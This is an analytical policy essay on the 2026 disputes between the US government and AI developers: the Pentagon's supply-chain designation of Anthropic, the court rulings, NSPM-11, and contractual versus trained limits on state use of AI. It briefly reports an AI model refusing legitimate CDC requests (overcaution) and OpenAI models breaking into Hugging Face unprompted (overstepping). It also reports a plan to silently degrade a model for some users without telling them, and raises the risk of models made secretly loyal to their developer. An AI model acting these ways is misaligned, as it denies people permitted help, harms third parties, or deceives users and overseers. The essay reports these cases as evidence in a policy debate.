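A government power to block AI models would pass to future officials, who may be corrupt. Wiblin recognizes this kind of risk when he discusses the Pentagon's contract. He suggests that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome limits on military AI because a less scrupulous person could hold the office later. He doesn't apply this reasoning to the power to block models.

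The Pentagon dispute shows how officials can invoke a law for purposes far from its original one. As Dwarkesh points out, they threatened Anthropic with two laws that have nothing to do with AI. One came from a 2018 defense bill and was meant to keep components from the Chinese company Huawei out of military hardware. The other, the Defense Production Act of 1950, let President Truman keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War.

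Dwarkesh expects a law written specifically for AI to be worse. He thinks the usual terms of AI risk, such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security", are so vague that they would give a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". An administration could call a model manipulative because it criticizes tariffs, or a security threat because it won't help with mass surveillance. It might even ban models with their own sense of right and wrong, on the grounds that a machine willing to refuse the government is an "autonomy risk".

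How much this counts against oversight depends partly on how legislators write the law. Amodei's list of four risks leaves out persuasion, so it would give a president no obvious way to block a model over tariffs. Loss of control, one of the four, is easier to misuse. A president who wanted obedient machines could say that a model that refuses illegal orders is out of control, so the law would need to rule that reading out.

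Narrow wording isn't enough, either. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public release. The apparent concern was cybersecurity, which nearly everyone considers a serious AI risk. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of one. If officials don't have to show their evidence, they can claim that almost any model poses a narrowly defined risk.

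Dwarkesh would rather ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance. He admits that some regulation is inevitable and could help companies coordinate on safety, since a company that spends more on safeguards falls behind rivals that don't. But he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a government wouldn't be tempted to abuse. His alternative also has a weakness, because a ban on harmful uses does little about a model that causes harm by accident. Cyberattacks were already illegal when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and no person had meant to attack the company.

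A power to block AI models is worth having if the disasters it prevents outweigh the abuses it allows, and anyone who thinks an abusive president is likely should expect a lot of abuse. Advocates can consistently want oversight and fear the state, yet still badly misjudge this tradeoff.

### Did the warnings arm the Pentagon?

The second charge is about consequences, so consistent beliefs are no defense against it. It goes roughly like this:

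1. Advocates told officials that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.
2. Officials came to believe this because advocates told them.
3. Officials who believe it will try to take control of AI away from private companies.
4. The control they take is the kind that advocates fear.
5. So advocates helped cause what they fear.

Some advocates did talk this way. In January 2026, Amodei told Bloomberg that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In a more careful essay that June, he compared current models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and said the most powerful systems might later resemble nuclear materials.

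*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, makes the charge of inconsistency most directly. AI companies spent years calling for controls like those on nuclear weapons, expecting to be the responsible stewards themselves. The government accepted that AI was too dangerous to leave unchecked but did not accept the companies as stewards. If AI is like a nuclear weapon, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does.

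In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson takes Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons literally. Nuclear weapons limit even the United States, which can bomb Iran but not North Korea for that reason. If AI becomes that powerful, a company that decides how the military may use it is building a power base that could rival the military. Thompson concludes that Anthropic must accept a subservient position and leave such decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. He says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and he favors new laws and stronger oversight to address surveillance.

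Thompson's argument supports the third premise but undercuts the second. He argues that governments respond to power itself, whatever anyone has called it. Anthropic would have built the same models and ended up in the same conflict even if Amodei had never mentioned North Korea. Thompson wrote in June, in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, that people who thought Mythos too weak to justify the government's order were missing the point, because the next model or the one after would be strong enough.

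Wiblin agrees that powerful governments often behave as Thompson predicts, but objects that Thompson moves from predicting this behavior to saying people should accept it. He also doubts that the nuclear argument explains what the Pentagon did. A government that had decided private companies were building something like nuclear weapons would worry about the whole industry. It would make rules against careless developers and leaks to China, propose legislation, and try to keep the support of AI researchers. In March 2026 he saw none of this. The government had punished one company over contract terms while that company's competitors carried on.

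That is good evidence about the Pentagon dispute but less convincing for the months that followed. By Leicht's account, officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its program for selected partners, and told OpenAI to delay releasing its 5.6 models. The president also signed Executive Order 14409. Congress still passed no law, but the government was now dealing with more than one company.

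The third premise also has problems. Dwarkesh thinks AI is less like a bomb than like industrialization, which also produced terrible weapons, including poison gas and bombers. Free societies restricted those weapons without letting the government requisition every factory. The Pentagon could also have turned to about half a dozen of Anthropic's competitors. Dwarkesh concedes that if only one organization could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it shouldn't be a private company. His disagreement with Thompson therefore depends on how many companies each expects to reach the frontier.

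As for the fourth premise, a delayed release is very different from a president with a loyal robot army, but Leicht explains how tightening controls might move a government from one toward the other. A security official asks whether someone could train the safeguards out of an open model, and the answer is yes. The official then asks whether a paying customer could find a jailbreak, or a spy could steal the model from a poorly guarded datacenter. Companies can only say that this is unlikely or would take time, which doesn't satisfy someone whose job is to prevent disasters. Each question gives the government a reason for another restriction, and companies increasingly have to ask permission to host, release or export a model.

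### What if nobody had warned them?

In March 2026, Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* described an "off the books" form of regulation that already existed. Congress had passed no explicit rules for the large models behind AI products, but the major AI companies kept national security officials informed of their progress. This arrangement requires only that officials are interested in a powerful technology and that companies want to stay on good terms with them, so it doesn't depend on anyone believing that AI might end the world.

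The immediate causes of the 2026 measures also had little to do with essays about existential risk. Leicht reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved because small banks were worried about cybersecurity. Sacks fought the original version of the executive order and won only a slight delay and a shorter review period. According to Thompson, the jailbreak that led to the June order seems to have come from Amazon.

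The warnings are harder to separate from the capabilities in the case of Mythos Preview, the earlier model that Anthropic announced in April and called too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic told officials in the same announcement that the capability existed and that they should fear it. If Anthropic had quietly released the model instead, officials might have learned about it from a bank that had just been attacked, and they would hardly have been calmer.

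The Pentagon dispute does little to support the critics' case, even though it might never have happened without the advocates. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use of Claude. A company with no qualms about surveillance would have agreed, and the military would have gained the same power with less publicity.

Silence could also have led to worse laws. Leicht's example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in a hurry after the September 11 attacks and which strengthened the executive. Dwarkesh recalls that the NSA then used the act's permission to collect records "relevant" to an investigation to justify collecting every phone record in America. If Congress waits for an AI disaster before legislating, it may act with similar haste.

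Advocates also helped create alternatives to the security agencies. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, took on the job of evaluating what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht thinks many people would feel much worse if an intelligence agency had done it. Both groups came out of the movement concerned about AI risk, and without them fewer outsiders could do such work.

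Advocates probably did make government control easier in one way. Leicht describes Anthropic as deeply security-minded and less willing to resist government control than any other leading developer. Most libertarians who might otherwise defend a company in its position dislike it. So advocates may have brought some controls about sooner and weakened opposition to them. But security agencies would very likely have paid attention to models that can break into banks anyway.

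### Lower standards in the name of security

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025) that talk of an arms race and existential risk leads the military to adopt AI that would fail ordinary safety engineering standards. If they are right, the national security framing makes the country less secure even if nobody seizes power.

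They contrast today's advocates with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and agreed with the decision to use it. Starr later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. He proposed that the risk of death from nuclear power should not exceed about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, roughly the level people already accept in everyday life. He thought engineers could estimate the risk, but society had to decide how much was acceptable. He saw technical experts making that decision themselves as a sign of an autocratic society.

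Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organizations now use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", but change what the terms mean, and that no elected body has said how safe is safe enough. They call this "safety revisionism".

Their paper dismisses existential risks as speculative and treats comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons as largely unfounded. The intrusions of 2026 make the dangers of frontier models harder to dismiss so quickly. But a real danger is a reason to set a threshold, and Starr proposed one even during a nuclear arms race.

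In the disputes of 2026, officials also accepted more risk from the military's use of AI than from the public's. Anthropic said its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted that restriction removed. Months later, the government cut off Fable 5 over what Anthropic considered a minor jailbreak. The company said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. If this became a habit, the state would keep using models that nobody else could get, and that exclusive access would make entrenchment easier.

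### Can Anthropic complain?

The June order came only days after Amodei had asked for a power to block models, and critics noticed. Siegler, in *Regulation for Thee, Not for Me*, brings up the old warning about being careful what you wish for, though he allows that the government's response was "garbled and mangled". Thompson asks why Anthropic would fight a government "doing exactly what you claim to want". Their complaint needs three premises:

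1. Anthropic asked for a government power to block dangerous models.
2. In June 2026 the government used that power against Anthropic.
3. Anyone who asks for a power loses the right to object to its use.
4. So Anthropic has no right to object.

The first premise is true. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, defends the second by going through Amodei's proposal clause by clause.

| What Amodei asked for | How Gyges says the June order met it | Problem |
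|---|---|---|
| A power to block models | The government blocked Fable 5 | The order covered only foreign nationals, though Anthropic had to disable the model for everyone to comply |
| A third party's assessment of the risk | Amazon made the assessment | Amodei wanted a government agency or evaluators that the government authorizes; Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers |
| A limit to four kinds of risk | The concern was cybersecurity | None |
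| Protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions | Anthropic can go to court | A court can act only after the model has gone offline |

Gyges is right that Amodei's essay doesn't say what the protective measures should be. A company that wants safeguards stronger than the ordinary courts should specify them before asking for the power. But on the day of the order, Anthropic said it supported a power to block models under a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government instead used existing export controls and sent a letter without details, so the second premise is false.

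The policy writer Dean Ball illustrates the difference in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. He imagines a country that doesn't license drugs, where some officials boast about the lack of licensing. A company that has long asked for stricter regulation develops a cancer drug that is lethal at a slightly higher dose, and chooses to sell it only to approved patients. The alarmed government starts to improvise, which is a poor substitute for the drug regulator the company had asked for.

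The third premise is wrong in any case. People who vote for an income tax can still dispute their tax bill. Anthropic may have lost some credibility, though. Gyges complains that it kept asking for more government power over AI after the government had changed hands and, in his view, mostly gone insane. He is criticizing the company's judgment, and the criticism is fair if the new government's conduct should have changed the company's estimate of the odds.

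Anthropic also damaged its own case for transparency. In its launch documents for Fable 5, it disclosed that the model would become less effective at helping people develop competing frontier models, and that the affected users would not be told. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it soon reversed the policy so that users would know when another model took over. But Thompson saw the original plan as proof that Anthropic was willing to alter its models silently to get its way, and the plan makes it awkward for the company to demand openness from the government.

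None of this affects whether the June order was justified. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute disagree with Anthropic's approach to regulation, but they also objected to the order. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes them calling it "nothing to celebrate". They warned that if the government keeps using export controls without explanation, companies will delay new models and the public will lose access to useful tools.

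## Can suppliers limit how the state uses AI?

A state that replaces soldiers and officials with AI loses people who could refuse its orders. It also comes to depend on the companies that make the AI, which can refuse too. Anthropic tried to rule out two military uses of its models, and the dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of whether a supplier's limits can hold.

### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

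American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. The agencies agreed to a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides to kill someone.

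At first, the Pentagon did not treat these two restrictions as a danger. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. He wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary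 Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 caused another dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. But Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude, and Michael never identified anything the company had done to stop it.

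Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

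Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon based the designation on two statutes. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice. The statutes' definitions are similar but differ in a few important words.

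| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization law for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, plus extracting data, but with "otherwise manipulate" in place of "otherwise subvert" |
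| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2-1 on September 25, 2026 |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks, and a company that argues openly over contract terms isn't carrying one out. The government first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle. It largely abandoned that claim because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Lin, that left only the complaint that officials could not trust a company that had criticized them in the press.

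The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the one it used came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees what milder measures he considered, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. The government conceded that no statute authorized his ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

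In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao applied the broader statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the judges read the statute's verbs as not requiring bad intentions. To "manipulate" a product can mean to arrange or control it skillfully, and to "deny" a function can mean declining to allow it. On this reading, Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk because of what it did, even if it acted for noble reasons.

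The two judges also gave a different answer on access. Anthropic cannot change a deployed model, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted by Bot Mutiny). The same is true of every AI supplier. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new Claude model before approving it, so they have a chance to catch unwanted changes. A defender of the ruling could reply that tests miss things and that only Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. But Anthropic refused publicly, and a company planning to sabotage its customer would have drawn less suspicion by accepting the terms.

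The difference in wording explains much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The wording doesn't explain the disagreement over free speech, because the First Amendment applies equally to both designations. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which rests on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon responded by giving it more work. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's long essay in January 2026 and acted only when the talks collapsed.

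This timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the designation, but weaker evidence that speech played no part. In the memo that gave the Pentagon's reasons, Michael blamed the rising risk partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law covered only intentional subversion by deceptive means. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

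The Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude is not at issue in any of this litigation. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendors, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But the designation also keeps Claude out of products that other contractors supply to the Pentagon. Few companies could afford to lose every customer that sells to the military, even if they could easily refuse one contract.

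Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations do. The panel had held that the lack of advance notice did no harm, because the company had later presented its case and lost.

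As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would. Morse points out that in three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit had reversed earlier rulings that sided with the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the full court acts.

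The government never entirely lost interest in Anthropic's products. Lin describes news reports from around April 2026 that the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos and that White House officials were discussing further collaboration with Amodei. A supplier with an unusually good model evidently keeps some bargaining power even after an official has declared it a danger to the country, though that power would shrink if competitors caught up.

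### What Memorandum 11 requires

While the lawsuits were under way, President Trump made the Pentagon's position policy for all the security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, tells them to adopt frontier models quickly and buy from several vendors. Under its most important rule for suppliers, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

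It is prudent for a state to refuse some supplier controls, such as remote shutdown. No army would buy a tank that its manufacturer could switch off during a battle, even if it trusted the manufacturer. But a rule against remote shutdowns would have changed little in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because Anthropic already had no way to shut down deployed models remotely.

It is less clear whether a contractual ban, or a refusal trained into a model, counts as a capability to "prevent use". A contractual ban does not stop a model from running, but Michael's memo called Anthropic's two restrictions an "operational veto", so at least one senior official would probably read the rule broadly.

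The memorandum also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The instruction covers subcontractors too. The document doesn't define a pattern. One refusal might not count, but a company that negotiates for months will usually repeat its refusal many times.

Agency heads can grant exceptions for uses such as testing, sharing threat intelligence or urgent operations. They must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. No exception can last more than a year, so a company working under one would need the agency's goodwill again when it expires, which gives the company a strong reason not to object to anything before then.

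Two more documents were due by September 3, 90 days after the memorandum. One was a classified annex, which could narrow or widen these rules without the public knowing. The other was a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without banning such weapons. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

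The memorandum keeps some language on civil liberties. Security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, build in ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders remain responsible for complying. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls this lip service. The criticism is fair on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds no new restriction. The ban doesn't cover the surveillance Amodei worried about, which is lawful because legislators hadn't anticipated AI. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court, which is standard for such documents.

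The termination rule could in theory protect civil liberties, but it is unlikely to do so often. It applies to conduct inconsistent with any of the memorandum's policies, including the ban on unlawful surveillance, so an agency should drop a supplier that keeps helping officials spy on people illegally. To do that, however, the agency would have to find that its own surveillance was illegal.

### The bans that disappeared

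Memorandum 11 rescinded President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. That guidance included the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which listed uses of AI that agencies had to avoid. The table compares most of those bans with the closest language in the new memorandum.

| Prohibited under the 2024 framework | Nearest language in Memorandum 11 |
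|---|---|
| Profiling or tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights | No unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | No use of AI to censor free speech |
| Working out someone's religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone | General protection of privacy and civil liberties |
| Inferring a person's emotional state, with narrow exceptions | General protection of privacy and civil liberties |
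| Making the final decision on a person's immigration status | Nothing specific |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight | General duties to test systems and hold commanders accountable |
| Removing the human from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | General language about the chain of command |

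Several of the old list's bans also covered only unlawful conduct, and it did not forbid mass surveillance as such. But it named particular practices, which made violations easier to recognize. An analyst told to use people's faces to sort them by political identity could have pointed to a line that forbade it, but under the new memorandum would have to argue from the Constitution or privacy law.

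Some of the bans may return, because the memorandum orders a new policy for AI in national security systems that should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. But like Anthropic's contract, the 2024 framework depended on the continuing consent of the people it restricted, and a new president removed it with one sentence after less than two years.

### Should executives or elected leaders decide?

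Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, thinks companies shouldn't impose such limits. Wiblin treats Luckey's argument as the best case that Anthropic acted undemocratically. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a term that sounds harmless, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier with a say in those decisions is helping to make government policy without having been elected.

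Michael's declaration in the California case supports this concern. He said Anthropic's leaders told him during negotiations on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, an officer who had to phone a company during an attack would have a serious practical problem.

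Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that becomes essential to military missions and then keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Wiblin accepts that the practical worry could be a reason for the Pentagon to end the contract and buy elsewhere. But he thinks Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean both that elected leaders should decide what the military does and that private citizens must help with whatever those leaders decide. Wiblin argues that a democracy needs the first, but that the second is closer to how China or North Korea treats its companies. He adds that Anthropic could not have cut the military off suddenly under its existing contract, and that the Pentagon soon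 accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI.

He also cites a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support letting AI companies restrict military use of their tools as to say that the military should use them however it wants. The result counters the suggestion that the restrictions defied the public. It does less to settle who should have authority, because majority support in a poll can't give a company the right to make policy, just as it can't give a general the right to ignore Congress. Many people might also answer differently if the question described a particular battle.

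Luckey's argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for domestic surveillance. Decisions about weapons involve tactics and risk, and an elected government has to make them quickly and sometimes in secret. A software company has no special authority over those decisions beyond its knowledge of how reliable the software is. But domestic surveillance targets voters, and a government that watches its opponents can weaken the elections that give it authority and hold it accountable. That authority is therefore a poor reason to allow the surveillance.

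Congress could settle much of the argument by writing either restriction into law. Elected leaders would then have made the decision, and it would be hard to accuse a supplier that followed the law of making its own policy. Until then, a contract clause that permits all lawful uses leaves the choice mostly to the executive branch when no law covers a particular use.

### Limits trained into the model

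A contractual limit works only if somebody notices when the customer breaks it. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its restrictions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so in practice it relied on the Pentagon to follow them. The national security version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores.

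A limit trained into the model doesn't require the supplier to monitor how the model is used. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues describe AI designed to refuse illegal actions even when its user or owner orders them. They contrast it with AI "henchmen", which would break the law out of loyalty to the person giving orders. They argue that the law should treat AI agents as having legal duties, and that the case for requiring AI to obey the law is especially strong in government, where it might exercise state power.

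American military law already sets a similar rule for human soldiers. They must obey lawful orders, but an order does not excuse an act that any reasonable person would know is illegal. The rule leaves commanders free to command in doubtful cases. A law-following AI could likewise refuse plainly illegal orders and pass doubtful ones to a human lawyer, since no military would deploy an AI that refused every doubtful order.

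Some developers publish rules aimed at seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to see itself as one of the many hands that a power grab has always required, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the resulting power remains subject to courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, listed mass surveillance among the harms that those models should never facilitate.

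These rules can apply where a law-following AI would offer no protection, such as when a leader changes the law and then uses it to shut down the opposition. But they require the AI to make a political judgment. Two honest people can disagree about whether packing a court is illegitimate, and each would be angry if the AI acted on the other's view.

Published rules also don't necessarily apply to the models that security agencies use. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and says that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A model might therefore refuse an ordinary subscriber's request while a different version answers the same request from an intelligence analyst, whose employer has far more power to abuse.

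The government has reason to distrust trained limits. In the California case, according to Lawfare, it worried that undisclosed guardrails might enforce a company's private moral views and endanger soldiers and civilians. Trained limits can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, but a general-purpose model can easily mistake its questions for a terrorist's. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin's record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

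Publishing the restrictions would answer the complaint that they are secret, but it would not satisfy an official who thinks a supplier should impose none. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law might cover a model that refuses orders, if shaping a model through training can count as "manipulating" it and declining to allow a use can count as "denying" it. The Pentagon would find it harder to make this argument against a law-following AI than against Anthropic's two restrictions, since it has only ever claimed a right to lawful uses. Memorandum 11 itself requires that AI systems operate in accordance with the law, and it defines the chain of command as a line of authority for accomplishing "a lawful objective". A supplier could cite both passages to defend a model that refuses criminal orders.

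Forethought's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups adds rules for the government as a customer. It proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests, that the military should buy AI from several providers, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that developers prohibit helping with coups in both their models' specifications and their terms of service for government contracts. If one of these safeguards failed, another might still work. Memorandum 11 also supports using several vendors, but it does so because it regards dependence on a single vendor as a danger to operations, whereas Forethought wants to prevent one compromised model from controlling the whole military. Using several vendors serves both aims, but it also makes any one supplier's refusal easier to ignore.

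### Who could change the limits

The supplier can change a trained limit in the next version of its model. It might do so voluntarily, to win a contract, or because officials threatened it. Anthropic gave up all but two of its usage restrictions in the 2025 negotiations and refused to drop those, but another company might have dropped them too. A developer able to make a model refuse a president's illegal orders could also make it secretly loyal to the developer.

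The government could remove some limits without the supplier's help. Memorandum 11 allows agencies to customize commercial or open-source AI and to develop their own. An agency that holds a model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing. The Pentagon also tests each version of Claude before approving it, and tests designed to detect sabotage by a supplier would also detect refusals meant to restrain the government. If a new version refused too many orders, officials without the weights could still keep the old one for a while, demand a different one or go to a competitor.

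A statute that required government AI to follow the law would be harder to remove than a contract or a company policy, because the president would need Congress to repeal it. Someone would still have to check that the models in use complied. If the same agency commissioned, tested and operated the model, a quiet change to its training could go unnoticed for years. Outside inspectors with access to the version the agency uses would be a better safeguard than a promise about how the developer trained the original.

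These limits also need to allow legitimate changes, because a model that nobody could retrain might go on enforcing a repealed statute or a misreading of the law that a court has since corrected. The practical aim is to require agreement from people who answer to different institutions, such as a developer, an agency and an outside auditor, so that no single official can rewrite the model's rules just before an election.

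### An order to profile Americans

The personal data that the government can buy in bulk is a useful test of these limits. Suppose an agency buys phone locations, shopping records and social media posts covering two million people in one city. It gives an AI two tasks. The first is to match the records to names and write a profile of each person. The second is to list everyone who attended at least two rallies against the president.

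No general federal law forbids agencies from buying such data, so the first task is probably legal, though the courts have not settled how far the Fourth Amendment protects people from it. The legality of the second is more doubtful because the Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as by attending a rally. The act makes exceptions, including one for records relevant to an authorized law enforcement activity.

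| Limit on the AI | Profiles of all two million people | List of people at the rallies |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden, but the model might still do it | Forbidden if it counts as mass surveillance, but the model might still do it |
| All-lawful-uses clause | Allowed if the agency's lawyers approve | Allowed if the agency's lawyers find that an exception applies |
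| Law-following AI | The model complies | The model refuses unless it accepts that an exception applies |

The effect of the contractual ban depends on the agency's honesty. A careful official would read the contract and cancel both tasks, but a dishonest one could run them on a secure network, and the supplier would find out only if an employee leaked the story. The supplier could then end the contract, but the profiles would already exist. The agency might also argue that the ban doesn't apply because "surveillance" means collecting information, and it had only sorted data it already owned. A good contract would explicitly cover purchased data.

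Under the all-lawful-uses clause, the supplier has no say over the first task. It could object to the second as illegal, but it probably wouldn't know about the task, and the agency's lawyers would decide first whether an exception applied. The people on the list might never learn of it, so it would be hard for them to sue. The clause leaves the public with only the protection the law already provides, which may be very little for purchased data.

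The law-following AI refuses when an official gives a plainly illegal order, so it doesn't need a leak or a lawsuit to work. But it still builds all two million profiles, because that task is legal. The agency could then sort them by rally attendance with an ordinary database program, which can't refuse illegal orders. To prevent this, the AI would have to consider what the profiles were for as well as whether building them was legal. It would then also refuse many innocent requests, since tax and health agencies match records to names too.

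The agency could also give the AI a legal memo stating that the rallies are part of an authorized criminal investigation. If the AI defers to the memo, it restrains the agency no more than the all-lawful-uses clause does. If it rejects the memo, it overrules government lawyers on a question of law, possibly without the secret facts they relied on. A sensible design might require a judge or an independent inspector to approve certain kinds of orders, including any list of people chosen for their political activity. The AI would then only need to confirm that the approval was genuine.

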